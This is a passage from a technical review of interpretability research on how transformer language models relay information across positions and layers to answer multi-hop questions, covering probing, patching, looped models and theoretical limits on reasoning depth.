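
Model size is the most obvious alternative explanation. Larger models are more accurate at +2, except that Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, beats Llama, with 8 billion. Mistral's lead is substantial (89% against 56% at +10 with the long definition), but this is one pair of models from different companies. The conversion results suggest that size helps full-attention models little on long texts. They are weaker evidence about relays of two to four hops, where a larger model might well have an advantage.

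Results from two studies of hybrids do not support the idea that global layers prevent a model from relaying. Global layers should make relaying worse, because training does little to reward a relay when the model can always fetch directly. Qiao and colleagues' hybrids did do badly when they lost their direct fetches, but Glimmer, also a hybrid, was the best of the five models when DeLise and Cromelin limited all its layers to 512 positions. The two results are compatible because Glimmer is over a hundred times larger than the other hybrids, and its task of choosing one of four codes requires much less information than their task of predicting the words of a long document.

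Training with windows may also help for a reason unrelated to relays. A model that regularly loses the first tokens of its text during training can't depend on them as attention sinks, so a rolling cache disturbs it less. If so, Llama and the Qwen models, which have full attention, would do badly in long tests because eviction damages their states in general.

The existing evidence best fits a combination of size and window training, though the role of the sinks is somewhat uncertain. Window training alone is not enough, since Chen and colleagues' model had plenty of it and still failed beyond six to eight hops.

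### A matched-training experiment

DeLise and Cromelin propose training models with the same architecture and data, but giving only some of them a rolling cache and tasks that require information to cross window boundaries. Testing the models on new markers, contents and distances would show whether they had learned a general ability to relay information.

To separate these explanations, one could train three versions of a model, with full attention, with sliding windows only, and with a mixture of the two, at two or more sizes. Each model would then be given the same test with the same 512-position cache, once with the first four tokens kept and once without. If training with windows is what matters, the sliding-window version should beat the full-attention version at every size. If size matters more, the larger models should outperform the smaller ones whatever their mask. A hybrid that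 does worse than the pure sliding-window model would suggest that global layers remove the training incentive to relay. If keeping the first four tokens closes most of the gap between the full-attention and sliding-window models, the full-attention models did worse mainly because they had lost their attention sinks.

The test should vary the relay tasks separately from the mask, because ordinary text may contain too few long dependencies for a model to learn to relay information. It should also vary the cache size at a fixed distance. Reaching a code 1,500 tokens back takes three hops with a cache of 512 tokens and six with a cache of 256, so this comparison separates the effect of the number of hops from the effect of distance.

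Qiao and colleagues' approach already covers much of this design, using full-attention and hybrid models matched for data and nearly matched for size. It doesn't include a version with only sliding windows, and its largest models have well under a billion parameters. DeLise and Cromelin found that the smallest models hardly relayed information, so the new models should be large enough for at least one version to pass the test.

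Accuracy alone would not show the route the code takes. To test whether one stretch of filler carried the code, researchers could replace its cached entries with those from a prompt with a different code, as in the "banana" swap. Repeating the swap for successive stretches, with a probe at each, would show where the relay runs and at which hop it fails.

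## Following multi-step questions through models with full attention

With full attention, distance never forces a model to relay information through intermediate positions, but a multi-step question may still lead it to do so. The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" names neither John Lennon nor Yoko Ono, so to complete it, a model has to recall that Lennon performed the song before it can recall that he married Ono.

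### From "Imagine" to Lennon to Ono

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) followed such questions through six Llama and Pythia models. They used Patchscopes, a method in which the model generates text from one of its own internal states, at the last token of "Imagine" and the last token of the prompt. For questions the models answered correctly, the table gives the share for which Patchscopes produced a given name at a given position, and the average layer at which the name first appeared.

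| Model | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at the last token | Ono at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40 layers) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
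| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36 layers) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In every model, Lennon becomes decodable at "Imagine" before Ono does at the last position. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model completes the first step at "Imagine" in the early layers, moves the result to the last position in the middle layers, and completes the second step there.

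The table is also consistent with both steps taking place at "Imagine", in which case only the answer would have to move to the last token. This could happen because every word except "is" is already available to the model at "Imagine". In three of the six models, Ono also appears at the last token earlier on average than Lennon does, although the two averages cover different sets of questions.

Biran and colleagues also blocked the last position's attention to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers. They report that information moved between the two positions in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, but they count a question if any of three methods, including blocking, detected the transfer. Blocking also can't show whether the information that moved was "Lennon" or "Ono". Replacing the state at "Imagine" with one from a question about the performer's birthplace could distinguish the two.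 A model that does the second step at the last position should still answer "Yoko Ono", while a model that moves a finished answer should answer "Liverpool".

### Feeding a late state into an earlier layer

Models often fail to answer a multi-step question even when they can answer each step separately. The second step seems weaker. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found substantial evidence that models recall the singer, Stevie Wonder, but only moderate evidence that they use that to identify his mother. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

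Biran and colleagues suspect that the first step often finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second. The evidence on timing is mixed. In four of the six models, the answer to the first step (such as Lennon) appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later when the model got the question wrong than when it got it right. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

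They tested the idea with back-patching. It takes the state at one position from a late layer $\ell_s$, puts it into an earlier layer $\ell_t$ at the same position, and lets the model continue from there:

$$h_i^{(\ell_t)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell_s)}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s.$$

The layers in between then process the state a second time. This produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and which of the two positions was patched.

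These rates count a question as repaired if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs. With that many attempts, some repairs may be due to chance. A fair control would patch in states from unrelated questions the same number of times and count how often the model answers correctly. The pattern across layers is better evidence than the rates. At the last token of Llama 2 13B, back-patching worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as expected if the second step needs the lower layers.

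Even so, back-patching gives the model both access to the early layers' knowledge and more layers of computation, so the method can't show which of them was missing.

### When the second relation comes last

The word order of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" suits a model with a causal mask, because both relations come before the song. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied the opposite order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The state at each word can't depend on later words, so the model can work out at "mother" that Mozart's mother was Maria, but it can look up Maria's husband, Leopold, only at "spouse" or later. Information about Maria therefore has to move to a later position, unless the model works out both steps there.

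This leaves few layers for the second step. In Llama 2 7B (layers 0 to 31), Yu and colleagues found that layers 7 to 20 retrieve general features of an entity, and layers 20 to 31 select the feature that fits the relation. The representation of "Maria" therefore forms at "mother" only in the upper layers. In failed questions, it reaches later positions at about layer 28, after the layers that retrieve Maria's own features.

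When the model is wrong, it usually prefers the intermediate answer. On 568 questions in which all three entities were people, it preferred the right answer (Leopold) in 52.3% of cases, the intermediate one (Maria) in 42.4%, and the one that skips the first step (Mozart's own spouse) in 5.3%. Yu and colleagues traced how much each position contributed to the output and found that "mother" contributed more when the model was wrong. Activation patching showed a similar trend. Both results indicate that the model used the intermediate result in the failed questions, but this result mostly raised the score of "Maria" itself. Finding an intermediate entity in a state, or even showing that it affects the output, therefore doesn't prove that the model completed the second step.

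Yu and colleagues see this as partial support for Biran and colleagues' explanation. The last few layers contain some of the knowledge for the second step, but its effect is too weak to overtake Maria.

Their remedy, back attention, lets a low layer attend to states from higher layers:

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(h_s W_Q)(h_t W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)(h_t W_V)\,W_O.$$

The queries come from the low layer's states $h_s$, and the keys and values come from the higher layers' states $h_t$, which the model computed in a first pass. The result $B$ goes into the low layer, and the model runs again from there. Unlike back-patching, this can move a result from a later layer to a different position. In the Mozart example, the last position at layer 6 attended mainly to the states at "mother" from layers 27 to 30.

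With back attention at layer 6, accuracy on Biran and colleagues' questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 3.9% to 34.6% in Qwen2.5 14B. However, the back attention was trained, while the baseline models had no extra training, so some of the gain may come from learning the format and the types of answer. Yu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training small models from scratch to add two or three numbers. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer model 92.5%, and a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%.

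### What the upper layers learn

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts, so they could control which facts each layer had a chance to learn. The model was trained on every fact by itself, but only some also appeared inside two-step questions. After long training, it could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance. Whether the first fact had appeared in other two-step questions made no lasting difference.

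The logit lens, which reads a state as a prediction, showed the intermediate entity forming by layer 5 at the position of the first relation. Zhang and colleagues then replaced that state with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model still answered correctly, and this change coincided with the rise in accuracy on new questions. This patching adds to the lens result by showing that the upper layers use the intermediate entity in a format that doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it.

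The failures occur because the upper layers never learn to look up single facts from an intermediate entity. By layer 5 the model has found the answer to a one-step question, so the upper layers only have to convert it into an output, and a linear map reproduces this conversion almost perfectly. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, the model answered all types of two-step question. This result supports the idea that the second step comes too late, and it gives a more specific reason for the failures than a shortage of layers.

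### Shortcuts

A model can answer some questions without the intermediate step. One example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate answer is 1984 and the final answer is the United States, but a model might give the final answer simply because Johansson is American. The paper describes two kinds of shortcut, in which the answer may often appear in the training data with either the subject or the relation.

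Biran and colleagues tried to exclude both shortcuts. They dropped a question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is". These filters catch only shortcuts strong enough to produce the answer by themselves. Ono's name often occurs near the song's, and a weaker association could raise her score without making her the top answer until the full question raises it slightly further.

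Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found signs of shortcuts on longer questions. They applied Patchscopes to questions of up to four steps that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On two-step questions, the entities appeared in the expected order. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became decodable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity did at the subject, at layer 5.6. Fitting four successive recalls into the first 4.2 layers would leave about one layer for each, so the model was probably predicting the answer from the subject and the wording.

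Averaging first appearances favours names the model produces often, since they are more likely to turn up by accident in an early layer. Liu and colleagues filtered out generations that looked accidental, but the order stayed reversed. In two-step questions, they also found the final answer at the subject token by about layer 5 in Llama 3, well before it appeared at the last token. This makes it more plausible that both steps, or a shortcut past the first, can happen at "Imagine".

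Their interventions, which inserted states from a run with a corrupted subject into a normal run, show that the early guess matters much more in GPT-J than in Llama 3. In GPT-J, early-layer states at the last few tokens affected the answer more than those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of steps. This pattern reversed most clearly in Llama 3, where the states at the subject mattered much more. So in Llama 3, an answer can be decodable from very early layers at the end of the prompt without contributing much to the output.

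### Family stories of increasing length

If a story states every fact, the model doesn't have to recall any from memory, and the number of steps is easy to vary. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used family stories of 2 to 10 steps. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model should continue with "daughter". If models work through the relationships step by step, stories with more steps should take more layers.

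Pretrained models from six series, with up to 14 billion parameters, showed only limited evidence of resolving longer stories in later layers. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for every story length and remained poor. The logit lens also sometimes disagreed with the model's output. In intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, it gave the right answer for up to half of the ten-step stories, but the model's final accuracy was 10%, partly because the model often predicted a blank to fill in.

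For causal patching, they changed one relation in a story, for instance from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed as well. They then restored the original state at a single position and layer. If $d$ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, recovery is

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{changed}}}{d_{\text{original}}-d_{\text{changed}}}\right\}.$$

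High recovery at the changed word means its information hasn't moved yet, or that the last position will read it directly from there. High recovery at the last position means the information has reached it. In layers where recovery is low at both, the information is spread over several positions, which may include relay positions.

In most models, information left the changed word at earlier layers when the story was longer. It also began to arrive at the last position earlier, but this later trend disappeared when Curth and colleagues repeated the test on stories with more varied relations. Starting earlier is also a weaker result than using more layers to combine the steps one after another.

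Fine-tuning made the pattern clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, here only in the attention layers. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of the lengths used in training. In the models with all weights updated, the answers to longer stories appeared in the lens at later layers, while in the LoRA models they appeared at about the same depth for every length.

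Patching gave a different result from the lens for the LoRA models, showing that both kinds of model use more layers to move information between positions when stories are longer. The results are compatible because the two methods measure different things. LoRA leaves the format of the states largely unchanged, so even if the model has combined the relations earlier, the lens can't read the answer until the layers where family relations were already readable before fine-tuning.

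Patching individual positions also showed that the states at later names in the story relayed information about early relations. This information reached those states before the model had processed the final sentence, and more of it took this route in the fully trained models. So these models seem to combine relations as they process the story, before the question specifies which two people it is about.

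The stories allow a shortcut, though. In a five-step story, for example, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother. A model can find that Juan is Kenneth's grandson by counting two generations down in one go and using the fact that Juan is male, without working out any relation in between. The fine-tuned models did learn to attend less to siblings, who rarely change the answer. The LoRA models solved stories of 11 to 15 steps, while the fully trained ones got worse at these lengths. But the family trees cover only three generations, so long stories consist largely of siblings, and success on them is weak evidence of a longer chain of reasoning.

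### A probe for every layer and step

Sesodia and colleagues used a task with fewer shortcuts. Each prompt arranges 16 numbered nodes in a cycle and lists the 16 links in random order. The model must start at a given node and follow a given number of links. The intermediate nodes are all known, so a separate probe can test for each one at each layer.

One experiment compared ordinary 32-layer transformers with looped ones that run a block of four layers eight times. At the higher of two learning rates, the looped design learned to follow up to 15 links in all five training runs, and the ordinary design in none. At the lower rate, the ordinary design succeeded in four of five runs.

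The probes read the position just before the answer, and a node counts as decodable once selectivity (the probe's accuracy minus that of a probe trained on shuffled labels) reaches 0.5. The table shows the first layer where this happened for four-step questions, in three runs of each design at the slower rate.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
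| Looped, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

The looped models advance through the steps steadily, while in the ordinary ones almost everything becomes decodable in the last few layers. In one ordinary run, the answer becomes decodable even before step 3. The probes read only one position, so they can't show what happened in the first 25 layers, when the ordinary models may have been joining links at other positions.

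Sesodia and colleagues describe the looped models as taking about one step per iteration when they have enough iterations, and several when they don't. The difference is small when measured in layers, at roughly three or four layers per step for each block size. On eight-step questions, a two-layer block finished within 12 iterations, or 24 layers, in two of the three runs they examined. Four-layer and eight-layer blocks finished within 32 layers.

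A cycle also allows a shortcut, because 12 steps forward lead to the same node as 4 steps back. Probes showed that the looped model tested for this took the longer, forward route. They decoded all 12 nodes on that route with a selectivity of at least 0.92, but the three intermediate nodes on the backward route with a selectivity of at most 0.29.

### Did patching confirm the steps?

To find out whether the model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues replaced them with those from a second prompt that had the same cycle but a different starting node. In two of the three runs they show, on six-step questions, replacing the states after the second iteration was enough to make the model give the second prompt's answer every time. In the third run, the states had to be replaced after the sixth iteration. The states at the end of the prompt therefore determine which answer the model gives.

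That doesn't show that the model reads the current node from them, because any state that identifies the second prompt's route would have the same effect, whether it holds the starting node, the current node or the final answer. A stricter test used a second prompt with a different cycle. If the copied state meant only "now at node 6, three steps to go", the model should have continued from node 6 along the cycle in its own prompt. It did so in at most 19% of cases in one run and no more often than chance in the other four. The copied state must depend on more than the current node, perhaps on other links of the cycle it came from.

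One run of the model with a two-layer block is stronger evidence against the step-by-step account, because it answered 99% of eight-step questions correctly even though the nodes for steps 2 to 7 never became decodable. It may have stored those nodes in a nonlinear form or at other positions, or it may have used a method that skips them. The logit lens results support the account even less, since only one run for each of the three block sizes showed the current node as the model's prediction while the loop advanced. There is good evidence that most looped models compute the nodes in order, but much weaker evidence that each step reads the decodable node from the step before.

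### How many steps fit into L layers

In principle, a transformer can follow a chain much faster than one step per layer, because different positions can work on different parts of the chain at the same time. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, calculated the limits on this speed under simple rules. In the first layer, the second token of each pair copies the first. In later layers, a position can attend to any earlier position that shares an item with it and copies everything held there.

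In the text "AB BC CD DE EF FG GH A", each pair is a link in a chain, and the final A prompts the model to say where the chain from A leads.

| After layer | Held at the final position | Held at the end of "GH" | Steps from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | GH | 0 |
| 2 | AB | FGH | 1 |
| 3 | ABCD | DEFGH | 3 |
| 4 | ABCDEFGH | ABCDEFGH | 7 |

In layer 2, the position at "GH" attends to "FG", which also contains G, and covers two links. In layer 3, it attends to "EF", which by then holds DEF, and covers four links. By then the final position holds ABCD. In layer 4, the final position attends to "GH", which also holds D, and collects the rest of the chain in one hop.

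The stretch of chain held at a pair doubles with every layer after the first, and the final position adds one such stretch at a time. After $L$ layers it has covered

$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{L-2} = 2^{L-1}-1$$

steps. A stretch can even triple if the text lists the links in a helpful order. In "AB BC DE CD A", the links on both sides of "CD" come before it, so in layer 2 it can attend to both and hold BCDE. The final position then covers four steps after layer 3 instead of three. If this is possible in every layer, the total becomes

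$$1+3+9+\dots+3^{L-2} = \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}.$$

A four-layer model could therefore follow between 7 and 13 steps, depending on the order of the links, whereas it could follow only 3 if it took one link in each layer after the first.

In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) used a similar argument to prove that $D$ steps need at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers. A position starts with two pieces of information, and each layer can at most triple the stretch it covers by adding that stretch's length in each direction. This bound is looser because it ignores the causal mask and lets even the first layer triple the stretch. It requires two layers for four steps, while Tian and colleagues' rules require three.

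Both calculations assume that a position can copy everything another position holds and keep the copied items separate. Real attention heads move only part of a state, so the number of dimensions matters as well as the number of layers. Tian and colleagues trained three-layer models on three-step chains and got 11.9% accuracy with 128 dimensions, 72.2% with 256 and 99.6% with 512.

### Which trained models combine links in parallel

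At least under Tian and colleagues' rules, their three-layer models must have followed more than one link at a time, because following one at a time would have given them only two steps. On four-step chains, which three layers can solve only if the links come in a suitable order, accuracy fell to 46.1%. On five-step chains, which should be impossible under the rules, it was 25.1%. So the models could sometimes find or guess the answer in a way the rules don't cover.

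*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found parallel merging by reconstructing which attention operations a trained model relied on. Each position stored the set of nodes reachable from its own node, and attention merged two such sets, which can double their size at every layer. In Li, Guo and Andreas's models of rearranged objects, the share of positions with a decodable result also grew exponentially with depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) builds the same principle into a network. If every node's memory covers paths of up to $r$ links, the next layer handles paths of up to $2r$ links by joining two stored halves.

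Other trained models go one step at a time, even though they could be faster. Muşat trained a 24-layer model with one head per layer on four-step chains. The model learned the first step with the heads in layers 14 and 21, then added one head in each of layers 22, 23 and 24 for the remaining three steps. Sesodia and colleagues' looped models also went one step at a time in most runs. Under Tian and colleagues' rules, five layers would be enough for 15 steps, but none of their models with eight layers or fewer learned the task.

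Spare depth is one likely reason. A model with 24 or 32 layers gains little from a method that needs only five, while a three-layer model has to use its layers sparingly. The training may matter just as much. Sesodia and colleagues started with one-step questions and gradually added longer ones. Muşat's models learned only when training also rewarded the intermediate results, and they always learned the steps in order. Both kinds of training reward a model for adding one more step to what it can already do.

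If a model merges links, a probe at the final position should find steps 2 and 3 appearing together, then steps 4 to 7 together. Sesodia and colleagues' looped models show no such groups. Their ordinary models don't either, but they could have merged links at the positions where the prompt lists them, which the probes didn't cover.

Merging also requires the later links to be in the prompt, where the model can join them before it has determined which one it needs. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" contains no token for Lennon and no statement about his marriage. The model therefore has to recall Lennon before it can recall his spouse, unless it has learned a direct association between the song and Ono.
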